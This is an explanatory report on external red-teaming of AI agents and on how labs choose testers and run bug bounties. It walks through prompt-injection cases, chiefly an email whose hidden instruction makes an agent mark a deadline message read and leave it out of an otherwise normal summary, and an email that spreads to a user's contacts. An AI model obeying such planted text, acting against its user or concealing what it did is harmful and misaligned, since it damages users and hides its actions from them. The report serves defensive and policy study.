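# External Red-Teaming of AI Agents: Whether to Separate It from Internal Testing, and How Labs Choose and Pay Outside Testers

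## What is red-teaming of an AI agent, and who does it?

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its flaws before an adversary does. An AI agent uses tools to act on a user's behalf. It can open web pages, send email, run code or make payments, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Companies that build agents attack their own products before and after release. They also let outsiders try, including invited specialists, hired firms, government institutes and members of the public seeking a reward.

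*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red as the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified systems. AI developers adopted the term much later. In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice has lost part of its original purpose, because earlier red teams questioned a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas many AI companies test a system they have already built.

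### How an agent works, and how people attack it

An AI agent is software that runs a language model in a loop. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the loop roughly as follows. The software sends a prompt to the model, and the model's output names a function to call and the inputs for it. The software runs the function, puts the result into the next prompt, and repeats these steps until the task is done. Anything the function returns, such as a web page or an email, therefore reaches the model as text, alongside the user's request and the developer's rules.

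Prompt injection exploits that mixing. It is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions, and it works because untrusted material ends up in the same prompt as instructions from someone the system ought to trust more. In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user, and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection the attacker never talks to the agent at all, and instead plants the text in something the agent will read. "Agent hijacking" is another name for the indirect kind, and the one that CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* prefers. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body within NIST.)

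A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something its rules forbid, such as instructions for a weapon. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many forbidden requests. The attacker is usually a user who wants an answer the model refuses to give. Jailbreaks and indirect injections overlap somewhat, since an attacker can also plant jailbreak text in a document, as Vassilev and colleagues note. But a jailbreak typically gets a user past the developer's rules, while an indirect injection typically makes the agent act against its user.

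### The email that hid a deadline

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case built for a public contest. A user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the agent uses its mail tool to retrieve the messages. One concerns a contract deadline. Another looks like marketing but is a fake, containing an instruction for the agent to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent does both, then gives the user an ordinary-looking summary of the rest. The user sees nothing urgent or unread and misses the deadline.

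Marking an email as read is normal for a mail assistant, so nothing in this looks like a break-in. The contest's designers chose harmful actions close to the agent's real task for that reason. The agent's interface may well log every tool call, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such logs are too long and complex for most people to inspect, so in practice an attack stays hidden as long as the final answer gives no clue. The set-up does favour the attacker, because contestants could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, while a real sender would first have to find out that the deadline email existed.

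In the email case, the user did nothing wrong but is harmed, along with the other party to the contract. This differs from a chatbot that someone has talked into writing something forbidden, where the user is the attacker and gets what they asked for. An attack through email can also spread. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that instructs a mail assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, which would carry the attack to people who had no part in choosing the assistant.

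The harm is also an action, so a tester has to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that tests of a language model check whether a prompt draws out a harmful text, while tests of an agent check whether a sequence of inputs across turns, tools and sessions draws out a harmful action. An agent can pass the first test and fail the second. In the email case, the summary described the remaining messages politely and accurately, so a tester would have to look at the mailbox to learn that anything had happened.

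It is less obvious where the fault lies. There are at least four candidates:

- The model treated a stranger's sentence as an order.
- The mail tool passed on the body of the email with nothing to mark it as untrusted.
- The permissions allowed a request to check for urgent mail to change the state of the mailbox.
- The product showed a summary and did not mention that it had altered a message.

A developer could work on any of these. If the developer removes the permission, for example, the deadline email stays unread in the inbox, where the user may still find it, even if the model is easily fooled. Vassilev and colleagues write that current defences do not protect fully against every technique, so designers may want to assume that injections will sometimes succeed and limit what a misled model can do. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which describes a platform for attacking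 agents under controlled conditions, provides some direct evidence that the surrounding software matters too. It reports that running the same model in different agent frameworks, meaning the code that wraps a model and runs its tools, could significantly change how the model behaved.

Testing the model alone is not enough, because the weaknesses that *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes, such as misusing a tool or acting beyond the authority of the person who gave the command, appear only while the agent is running. Testing the whole agent is awkward because the tester often has no source code and can only converse with it, and every exchange with a hosted agent costs money and counts against a usage limit. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red-teaming in general for concentrating on models and neglecting the systems around them. This criticism seems stronger for agents than for chatbots,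 because so much of an agent is the system around the model.

### Inside and outside testers

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit account of who does red-teaming. It defines an internal red team as a dedicated team at the lab or company, and an external one as outside stakeholders, "sometimes in collaboration with a lab or company", so external testers need not be people the developer chose or paid.

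Labs choose between internal and external testers mostly for practical reasons: timing, expertise, and how sensitive the intellectual property is. Internal teams are useful early, when they can make first observations and suggest where outsiders should look, and when legal or property concerns make outside testing impractical. OpenAI uses outsiders to find new kinds of risk, stress-test safeguards, bring in specialist knowledge and get an independent view. Scientists, for instance, helped judge how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts make results more trustworthy because they reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest".

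Ahmad and colleagues are describing their own company's programme, and the independence they describe has limits. They say that internal staff generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they know the model and have seen the earliest results, and that outsiders then narrow or widen the list. Little of the paper concerns agents. Its examples of past findings involve chat, voice and image models, and tool use is one row in a table of possible testing areas that also includes law, medicine and elections.

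Outsiders reach an AI company's systems by several routes:

- In a selected red-teamer programme, the developer picks a group of people, often for their knowledge of a field, and briefs them for a set testing campaign. OpenAI has brought in outside experts for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.
- A contracted firm sells red-teaming as a service. The developer hires the firm, and the firm supplies the testers.
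- A private bug bounty pays for valid reports of flaws, but only from people whom the developer has admitted. OpenAI (2026) runs such campaigns from time to time on particular harms, including biological risks in ChatGPT Agent.
- A public bug bounty makes the same kind of offer to anyone. OpenAI has had one for conventional security flaws since April 2023, which according to Infosecurity Magazine had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, when the company added a second public bounty for safety and abuse.
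- In a prize competition, an organiser puts up a set of target systems for a limited time and the entrants who break them share a prize pool. Gray Swan, the company that hosted the contest behind the email example, runs an online arena for this.
- A government institute tests with its own staff or helps others to do so. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed new hijacking attacks together, which CAISI then ran alongside the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a public test suite for agents.
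- A research grant pays an academic or independent group to study a type of attack. The usual result is a paper, where a bounty hunter would send in a report about one product.

These routes overlap in practice. AI developers and both government institutes contributed to the Gray Swan contest, and the institutes received its data. Some outsiders also test systems without being invited or expecting payment. A company may offer them a vulnerability disclosure programme, a channel for reporting flaws where it promises to review reports but not to pay for them. It may also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against good-faith testing within stated rules.

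### What happens to a flaw once someone finds it

AI companies have largely borrowed software security's established terms for handling reported flaws. Triage is the first check on a report, in which staff decide whether the flaw is valid, new, in scope and serious, and send it to whoever can fix it. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay.

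Two abbreviations come up often. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an identifier for a publicly known flaw, made up of a year and a number, so people discussing or fixing the flaw know they mean the same one. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how easily an attacker can exploit it and how it affects the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A score of 9 or higher is critical.

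Neither fits agents perfectly. A flaw in a mail connector can have an affected version and a patch, like other software bugs. A model's tendency to follow instructions in an email is harder to trace to one line of code, and it may not appear every time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, some failed. Testers therefore tend to report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a hijacking only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time.

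### Two questions about how to organise the work

Separating outside testing from internal testing could mean using different people, funding it from a different budget, or letting testers publish without the developer's approval, among other things. The case for separation starts from the conflict of interest that Ahmad and colleagues mention. But outsiders who are cut off from internal staff may know less about the system and spend time on flaws the company has already found.

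It is unclear whether agent security needs a process separate from labs' existing expert programmes. Someone who can judge whether a chatbot's answer would help to make a pathogen may have no particular skill at noticing that a mail assistant has too many permissions. But a second process costs money, and some flaws would not fit clearly into either one.

A lab can answer these questions separately. It could give agents their own reporting channel but leave every decision about the reports to its own employees, or it could hand all outside testing to an independent body that treats agents as one subject among many. OpenAI's current bounties are closer to the first option. Its public safety bounty covers hijacked agents but excludes jailbreaks, leaving certain harm types to private campaigns. OpenAI's own safety and security teams triage the reports and can move them between the two public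 bounties.

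## How do labs choose their outside red-teamers?

In a selected red-teamer programme, a lab chooses people before testing begins, rather than screening reports after they arrive as it would in a bug bounty. Its choices about whom to invite and what to show them therefore limit what the testers can find. OpenAI has explained its choices in some detail, mainly in a November 2024 white paper by Ahmad and colleagues.

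### How OpenAI plans a campaign

OpenAI starts with threat modelling, which means listing the ways a system could cause harm and deciding which deserve attention. Ahmad and colleagues say this draws on the abilities that staff expect to have improved, topics on which earlier models broke content rules, the context of the release, and how people will probably use the product. Ideally, each area of testing also has a starting question of the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

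The areas a lab wants to test determine which testers it needs. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias in how the model represented people, so it needed testers with different experience. Besides expertise, the ideal mix of testers may depend on education, gender, age, location and languages.

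The white paper's sample question on tool use is about where browsing, running code or connecting to other systems gives a model abilities that might pose risks, such as making purchases or financial transactions. The risk there comes from the model or its user. None of the sample questions covers whether a stranger's email could make an agent act against its user. Ahmad and colleagues call the list illustrative, and OpenAI has since asked outsiders to look for security flaws in an agent. But a lab that planned a campaign from this list would probably recruit chemists and election specialists before anyone who knew how to hijack an email assistant. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots.

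### Which version the testers see

The next decision is which version of the system to hand over. Ahmad and colleagues compare four, which differ in how many safeguards are in place:

| Version | What the lab gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | An early view of new abilities, in time to inform the first rounds of post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant) | The model is harder to use and may not show everything it can do. It behaves less safely than the product will, and preparing it can take separate technical work |
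| Before release, some safeguards | Tests of the model's own safeguards, such as refusals, in time to shape the safeguards around it | Safety still differs from that of the released product |
| Before release, safeguards on both model and system | Tests of some safeguards outside the model as well | The live product's rule enforcement, detection and response may be missing |
| After release | Tests of the whole product as users meet it, including tools and live enforcement | The lab learns of a problem only after users have had access |

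Early testing leaves more time for repairs, but the results may no longer apply once the lab changes the model. This trade-off looks worse for agents than for chatbots. Ahmad and colleagues mention tool use only when discussing the released version, and testing an agent without its real tools and permissions reveals little about how someone might hijack it. A lab that waits for a realistic test therefore exposes users to the agent before that test takes place.

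One way around this is to split the access into two stages. OpenAI gave CAISI, the US government centre, early access to ChatGPT Agent so that the centre's experts could start to understand the architecture before launch. They then attacked the released system. The early access did not by itself protect the first users.

Some outside testers get more access than any of the four levels provides. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several organisations could read GPT-5's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and that biosafety and cybersecurity testers tried the model both with and without safeguards. OpenAI treats these assessments, which check claims about what a model can do, as separate from red-teaming, in which testers try to break particular safeguards.

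### Instructions, interface and report

To guide testers, OpenAI may tell them about the model's known abilities and limits, its existing safeguards and the priority areas for testing. Instructions for exploratory work are often open-ended and let testers choose what to examine, while a more structured campaign can specify the topics, the threat models and the format for reporting findings.

The interface also affects how testers work. API access suits testers who can code, because they can send many prompts automatically. The ordinary product shows testers what a user would see, and a specialised feedback platform can display several answers side by side. A data-labelling platform encourages testers to stick to set tasks, and Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to explore more in an interface that looks like ChatGPT.

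At the end, each tester documents the findings, usually in a set format that covers the prompt and the answer, the type of problem, and a risk rating with reasons. OpenAI can then reuse the prompts in automated tests. For DALL-E 3, staff took prompts from red-teamers, used GPT-4 to generate more like them, and checked whether the system refused or rewrote each one. The format is less suitable for agents. For the hidden deadline email, a prompt and an answer would leave out the step that caused the harm. Ahmad and colleagues accept that documentation will have to change as models call other tools and systems.

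### The first decision and the last

OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test. Their priorities then guide who joins the red team, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a summary of the white paper. Outsiders can add priorities later, but the original ones have already influenced which outsiders are present. If nobody inside the lab expects a problem, the lab may never invite the person who would recognise it.

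There is some evidence that the outsiders do escape this limit. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked, which Ahmad and colleagues give as an example of a new risk. Red-teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, and OpenAI then built further tests around hidden messages. But OpenAI chose to report these successes, and they don't show how often a campaign missed something because it had the wrong people.

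Internal teams also make the final decisions after a campaign. They decide whether each example breaks an existing policy and, if no policy applies, whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues concede that outsiders and the company may disagree about what counts as safe. They write that red-teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company and ways to hold the company accountable for what testers discover, but the campaign steps they describe include neither.

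The usual argument for internal control is that internal teams understand their systems deeply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes this argument and adds that third-party assessments complement internal work but don't replace it. This seems right for the first draft of a test plan, which someone unfamiliar with the system would struggle to write, but it is a weaker reason for letting the same company decide alone which findings matter.

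### The OpenAI Red Teaming Network

In 2023 OpenAI invited applications to its Red Teaming Network, a pool of experts it could call on throughout a product's development instead of recruiting afresh before each major release. It listed seven criteria:

- expertise or experience in a field relevant to red-teaming
- passion for improving AI safety
- no conflicts of interest
- a diverse or traditionally under-represented background
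- diverse geographic representation
- fluency in more than one language
- technical ability, marked as not required

The company named 26 fields of interest, including cybersecurity, chemistry, child safety and steganography (hiding messages). Applicants did not need to have worked with AI before.

OpenAI decides who joins its pool of outside red-teamers, then chooses among the members for each project. Members are paid, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and might contribute as little as five hours a year. OpenAI promised to favour new perspectives in later campaigns so that the same people would not always get the work.

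It is unclear whether the Network still operates in 2026. Applications closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI wrote at the time that it might reopen them "in the near future", but as of November 2026 its page still gives the 2023 closing date. The company was still using the Network in April 2025, when it described its testing to the OECD in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI cited "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" as evidence that its GPT-6 Astra model was more robust than its predecessor, but the external testers need not have come from the Network. Anyone who learned to attack agents after 2023 seems to have missed the call for applications, which closed well before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent.

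OpenAI has also found outside testers in other ways. Its *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to try its next frontier models before release. The company also relies on specialist organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, two independent groups that evaluate advanced models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work alongside its own teams, using its models to look for weaknesses in its systems.

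The company's description of these organisations is looser than the Network's seven criteria. It mentions "deep expertise" in evaluating important risks and the need for stable funding and rigorous methods. These are sensible expectations of an organisation that will handle an unreleased model, but they also favour groups that already have staff, money and secure computers over a capable individual working alone.

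### Anthropic asks for a record of jailbreaks

Anthropic runs a private bounty for universal jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping with weapons. When Anthropic (2025) opened a round in spring 2025, it sought experienced red-teamers or people with "demonstrated expertise in identifying jailbreaks in language models". Researchers from the previous year's bounty took part from the start. Anthropic said it kept the round invite-only so that staff could answer submissions promptly.

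Anthropic now reviews applications on a rolling basis, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). It invites successful applicants through HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounties, and gives them free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers. They also get a set of harmful biological questions that a jailbreak should get the model to answer.

This is nearly the reverse of how OpenAI chose members for its Network, where it wanted knowledge of a field and treated AI experience as optional. Anthropic's questions and grading rubric supply the biology, so a participant mainly needs to be good at breaking classifiers. A self-taught hobbyist could qualify where a virology professor who has never attacked a model might not.

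Newcomers need a track record before Anthropic will admit them to its programme. One authorised way to build one is to enter public contests. People outside the programme can still report universal jailbreaks they find on public forums or social media, if these concern biological threats. But people skilled at hijacking agents have little to contribute to the programme, because its main target is harmful biological information.

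The public also learns little about who the testers are. Participants can disclose their own involvement but cannot identify anyone else without permission. This may protect people who know dangerous jailbreaks from unwelcome attention, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic invites a wide group or a small one.

### Microsoft gives money to universities

In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, which it calls an extension of its AI Red Team. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, most AI safety testing still happens inside individual organisations, and finding some failures takes specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge that no internal team can match.

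The alliance has two parts. In one, Microsoft has given unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, which study topics such as how people can attack or manipulate AI systems and how AI can help defenders. Microsoft says it does not want to steer this research towards its own product requirements, so a lab could accept a gift without ever testing a Microsoft agent. In the other part, Microsoft is building a network of specialists who will join its red-teaming directly when its own staff lack knowledge of a language, a culture or a type of attack.

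Microsoft chose the labs and said it aimed to support researchers already working on hard safety problems. It has not otherwise explained how it compared candidates, and its announcement contained no open call for either the gifts or the specialist roles. Microsoft named some of the institutions that received gifts. The gifts go only to universities, so independent researchers and small security firms could take part only as specialists, and Microsoft has not said how to become one.

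Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, reports that the University of Washington received $25,000 for the lab of Emily Tseng, who studies digital safety and how technology affects relationships. Tseng joined the university that spring after a postdoctoral fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to the company's AI safety work. That experience could make her an excellent choice, and one case out of 18 can't establish a pattern. But a company that picks from people it knows will tend to find those who share some of its assumptions, and without published selection criteria, outsiders can't tell how much this happened.

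### The problem of "early winners"

Ahmad and colleagues warn that early access may also give red-teamers an unfair advantage in research or business, since they often have research interests or other stakes of their own. They call this "picking early winners." For GPT-4o, external testers had access to successive versions for several months before release. In that time, a biologist could plan a study around the new model, or a security firm could start building a defence against a weakness its competitors had not seen.

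Ahmad and colleagues write that the issue "needs addressing", but they propose no remedy. OpenAI left it out of the shorter list of limitations in its public summary of the paper. The Network's rule against conflicts of interest does not obviously solve the problem. Experts usually have something to gain from knowing where their field is going, and a lab that excluded everyone with such a stake would lose many of its best candidates.

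Contracts can help somewhat. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, including a clause that bars them from using confidential information commercially or for anything else outside the work. The clause would cover a firm that copied a test result into a sales pitch, but it would be much harder to enforce against someone who had merely learned which products would soon be worth building.

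Giving some researchers a head start is probably desirable. Those who study a model before launch can publish soon after it, when the public most needs an independent opinion and other researchers are only getting their first look. Ending early access to make things fair would leave everyone knowing less at release. Rotating the testers seems better because it spreads the advantage, although the lab loses some of the experience that returning testers bring. OpenAI's promise to favour new perspectives suggests rotation, whereas Anthropic began its 2025 round with the previous year's participants.

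The size of the advantage also depends on what testers see. Anthropic's ongoing bounty mostly offers a copy of a model and classifiers that are already live, so participants get free use and a set of test questions but not much advance knowledge. Its 2025 round gave participants more advance knowledge because those classifiers were unreleased. Microsoft gives money, which gives the chosen labs an advantage over others but not necessarily an early look at any product.

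### Can outsiders check the selection?

Labs have recently come under some pressure to name their testers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked AI developers which organisations had tested their models before release, and recorded their replies in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). One developer said it worked with outside organisations but preferred not to identify them. OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs. Readers can't check an assurance that unnamed experts took part, but if they know a tester's name they can look up who funds it and what else it sells.

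For individual testers, a lab may publish totals instead. OpenAI reported that more than 100 external red-teamers worked on GPT-4o, and that together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. This partly addresses Microsoft's complaint about narrow internal teams. But if each person tested in one language, there were only about two testers per language, and readers can't tell from the totals whether either of them knew anything about security.

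Labs' published criteria rarely mention skill at hijacking agents. OpenAI's Network listed cybersecurity as one of 26 fields, and Anthropic's private bounty is about biology. Microsoft funds work on attacking AI systems, but it presents EXTRA partly as a move beyond prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that researchers can apply to OpenAI's private bounty campaigns as they arise. But the ChatGPT Agent campaign mainly tests whether the agent will give forbidden biological answers. Someone who can make a browser agent leak its user's data would do better with OpenAI's public safety bounty, which is open to researchers without an invitation.

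## How does a bug bounty for AI agents work?

OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts reports from people it has never vetted, so its rules mostly concern the reports themselves. A bounty hunter reads the rules, attacks a product, and writes up what worked. If the report passes triage, the company pays for it.

This procedure comes from conventional software security. It is harder to apply to agents, mostly because a hijacking often can't be traced to one line of code and doesn't succeed every time.

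### A report's path through OpenAI's safety bounty

Suppose a researcher discovers that instructions hidden in an email can make ChatGPT Agent forward the user's bank statement to a stranger. She first has to check that this is in scope. When OpenAI launched the bounty on 25 March 2026, it listed three kinds of agent behaviour:

- An attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent, which then does something harmful or leaks the user's sensitive information.
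- An OpenAI agent does something disallowed on OpenAI's own website at scale.
- An OpenAI agent does something else that could be harmful, if the report shows "plausible and material harm".

The bounty also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account controls, such as evading a ban. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists products that testers can attack, including the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services. The bounty also covers flaws in integrations that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an agent to other software, but testers must obey the terms of any third party involved.

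The bank statement clearly belongs in the first category. The hidden deadline email from the Gray Swan contest is harder to classify. The attacker's text took control of the agent, but a triager might not regard marking one message as read as a harmful action, even though it caused the user to miss a deadline.

The researcher must then show that the hijacking works at least half the time. For the highest rewards, OpenAI also wants a severe, consistently reproducible problem and clear steps for fixing it. The steps are hard to write for someone who can't see the agent's code. She can suggest that the agent ask before forwarding an attachment, but she can't know whether OpenAI has already tried that.

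The researcher submits the report through Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bounties. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams triage it and may move it between the two programmes, depending on its scope and who is responsible for the problem. The report stays in the safety bounty if the agent simply obeyed the email, but belongs in the security bounty if a connector let the attacker reach data beyond their permissions. The researcher doesn't need to work out which happened before reporting it, which helps because she saw only that the statement arrived in the wrong inbox.

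OpenAI then decides, at its own discretion, whether to pay and how much. The safety bounty follows the security bounty's rules with some additions, according to SecurityWeek. Under an earlier version of those security rules, OpenAI first rated a report's priority using Bugcrowd's standard list of flaw types, then adjusted the rating for the likelihood and impact of an attack. It promised a detailed explanation to anyone whose report it downgraded. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, counted two rewarded vulnerabilities within days of the launch.

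### Why jailbreaks go to private campaigns

General jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are trivial, such as making a model swear or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI handles some serious jailbreaks in occasional private campaigns. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex. Entrants had to find one prompt that would get answers to all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI invited red-teamers it already trusted, considered new applicants, and required everyone to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

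A campaign like this is easier to judge than an open bounty because OpenAI sets the target beforehand. Under its earlier security rules, OpenAI rejected reports of model safety problems on the grounds that they are not discrete bugs that staff can fix directly, and recommended a feedback form instead. The 2026 safety bounty partly reverses this, but OpenAI still prefers problems with a clear fix. For flaws outside its listed categories, it considers a reward only if the report identifies a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

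In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google gave different reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who performs it, which makes the harm to users hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw.

Google's first reason doesn't apply to a hijacked agent, because the attacker and the victim are different people. The second still applies, because two emails with different wording might exploit the same weakness. Anthropic pays one bounty for all vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, which is sensible for ordinary code. But if the underlying cause is that a model follows instructions in text it retrieves, nearly every prompt injection is a duplicate of the first. It would be better to treat two attacks as the same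 flaw if one fix stops both, although nobody knows whether it does until the company has tried it.

### The 50% rule

An attack that works in 30% of tries fails OpenAI's test, but it could still be dangerous because an attacker can try again. If each try is independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. For an attack with success rate p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

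| Success rate per try | Meets the 50% rule? | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | No | 40% | 99% |
| 30% | No | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | Yes | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not fully independent. Ten emails to one person might all fail because the same filter catches them, and someone might notice the attack after the third. But an attacker can target many people's agents instead. If 10,000 agents each read one copy of an email that works 30% of the time, it hijacks about 3,000 of them.

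There are good reasons to require a minimum success rate. Models vary from one run to the next, so a triager can't learn much from one successful transcript. Without a threshold, a hunter could run a weak attack thousands of times and submit the one success. A minimum also makes it easier for developers to check whether a fix worked. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time, and OpenAI makes a change that has no effect. There is still about a 60% chance that the attack would fail in all ten of ten test runs, making the useless change look like a fix. If the attack worked half the time, the chance of ten straight failures would be only about one in a thousand.

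However, these reasons support a threshold below 50%. Repeated attempts make a 30% attack dangerous, but they also make it fairly easy to check, because ten runs would reveal at least one success 97% of the time. The rule makes more sense as a way to save staff time for the most reliable attacks, but risk also depends on how much harm an attack does. A 30% chance of leaking a bank statement seems much worse than a 60% chance of deleting a newsletter.

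The success rate is also hard to measure near the 50% threshold. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many times to try an attack. If triagers tried each attack ten times and required five successes, they would reject an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% in 38% of such tests. An attack with a true rate of 30% would pass 15% of the time.

A hunter whose attack works 30% of the time can rework it until it qualifies, which takes time but gives OpenAI a clearer example to study. The hunter might also give up, and OpenAI may then never hear about the weakness. OpenAI states no percentage for the third category of agent behaviour, but it is unclear whether it would accept an unreliable hijacking there after excluding it from the first category.

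### Is a hijacked agent a security flaw or a safety flaw?

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that require a fix, from abuse risks, which usually come with a feature that people want. For an abuse risk, the company keeps the feature and adds protections against large-scale misuse. Agent hijacking has elements of both. An attack on a mail assistant, for example, uses only its abilities to read and send messages, which users want, but it gives a stranger a private document, which security teams are supposed to prevent.

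Companies handle this overlap differently. OpenAI has two bounties and moves reports between them. Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, has a single panel that checks each report against both the abuse and security reward tables and pays the higher reward, according to SecurityWeek. Google also defines its main categories by what happens to the victim, such as changes to their account or data, or theft of sensitive data. The reward depends on whether the product is a flagship, a standard product or a more minor one.

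Google's approach seems the simplest for bug hunters because they can describe the damage without knowing what caused it. The deadline email might qualify as a change to the victim's data, although Google could still decide the change was too small to matter.

Anthropic separates the two subjects more sharply. In May 2026 it closed its unpaid disclosure programme and sent everyone to its bounty on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says the bounty covers its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and other problems with what a model writes are out of scope, but finders can email them to a separate address.

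Anthropic's bounty policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, normally asks permission before running commands, and Anthropic accepts reports of ways around this check. It expects to close many of these reports as duplicates because it is working on a general fix. If a user has already allowed an agent to send email, and the agent obeys a hidden instruction to send one, no permission check has failed. Anthropic might call this a flaw in the product, or a model response and therefore out of scope.

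Anthropic's private jailbreak bounty doesn't fill the gap, because it covers universal jailbreaks of its classifiers. Anthropic sends technical vulnerabilities back to the security channel. Someone with an effective prompt injection against a Claude agent may have to submit it to find out whether it qualifies for a bounty.

### When the company holds the user responsible

Companies also exclude some attacks because they think the user accepted the risk. The code-hosting site GitHub gives the fullest explanation in *Raising the bar*. If an attack works only when the user seeks out an attacker's material and engages with it, GitHub regards the user's decision to trust that material as the security boundary. Its examples include prompt injection through "content the user chose to feed to an AI tool" and unexpected output from a language model that processes untrusted input. Microsoft owns GitHub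 but runs separate bounties for its own products, so GitHub's position doesn't necessarily apply to them.

GitHub has some reason to exclude attacks that rely on the user trusting something malicious. It hosts over 600 million repositories and can't promise that all of them are harmless. Someone who downloads and runs a stranger's program takes a risk that GitHub could remove only by preventing people from sharing programs. GitHub still wants reports of attacks that bypass one of its real security controls without requiring that trust.

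The argument is much weaker for AI tools. GitHub counts asking an AI tool to analyse untrusted code as a decision to trust that code, but people often ask for an analysis to decide whether to trust it. Reading a file is also much less risky than running it if the software works properly. An agent that follows instructions in the file removes that difference, and the user has no obvious way of knowing that it will.

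GitHub's rule depends heavily on what "chose" means. A user who pastes a suspicious document into a chat has chosen it, but a user who asks for urgent emails has chosen the task and not the individual messages, least of all the fake one. OpenAI's description of hijacking has no such condition. It mentions only an attacker's text and a victim's agent, so OpenAI might reward a finding that GitHub rejects if it affected a similar OpenAI product.

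Anthropic makes a narrower exclusion. Claude Code has a mode in which it can edit any file in the current folder without asking each time. If other software on the computer then runs one of those files, Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the person who switched the mode on, not a vulnerability. This is easier to defend than GitHub's exclusion because the user changed a particular setting. But the user may have understood it as permission to edit files and not thought about which other programs would run them.

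### What Bugcrowd and HackerOne do

Bugcrowd hosts OpenAI's public bounties, and HackerOne hosts those of Anthropic and GitHub. The platforms publish each company's rules, receive the reports, and keep a record of how each hunter's reports turned out. HackerOne's record includes a score called Signal, which rises with valid reports and falls with bad ones. Anthropic requires hunters to use an email address from HackerOne and label their web traffic with their HackerOne name, which helps its staff investigate and confirm reports.

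Many companies also pay the platform to do the first round of triage. GitLab, which makes software for developers, describes its arrangement in *HackerOne Process*. HackerOne's staff look at a report first. If they pass it on, a GitLab security engineer validates it, enters it in the company's own tracking system, and calculates a CVSS severity score, which helps determine the payment. GitLab therefore makes the final decision, but may never look closely at a report that HackerOne rejects.

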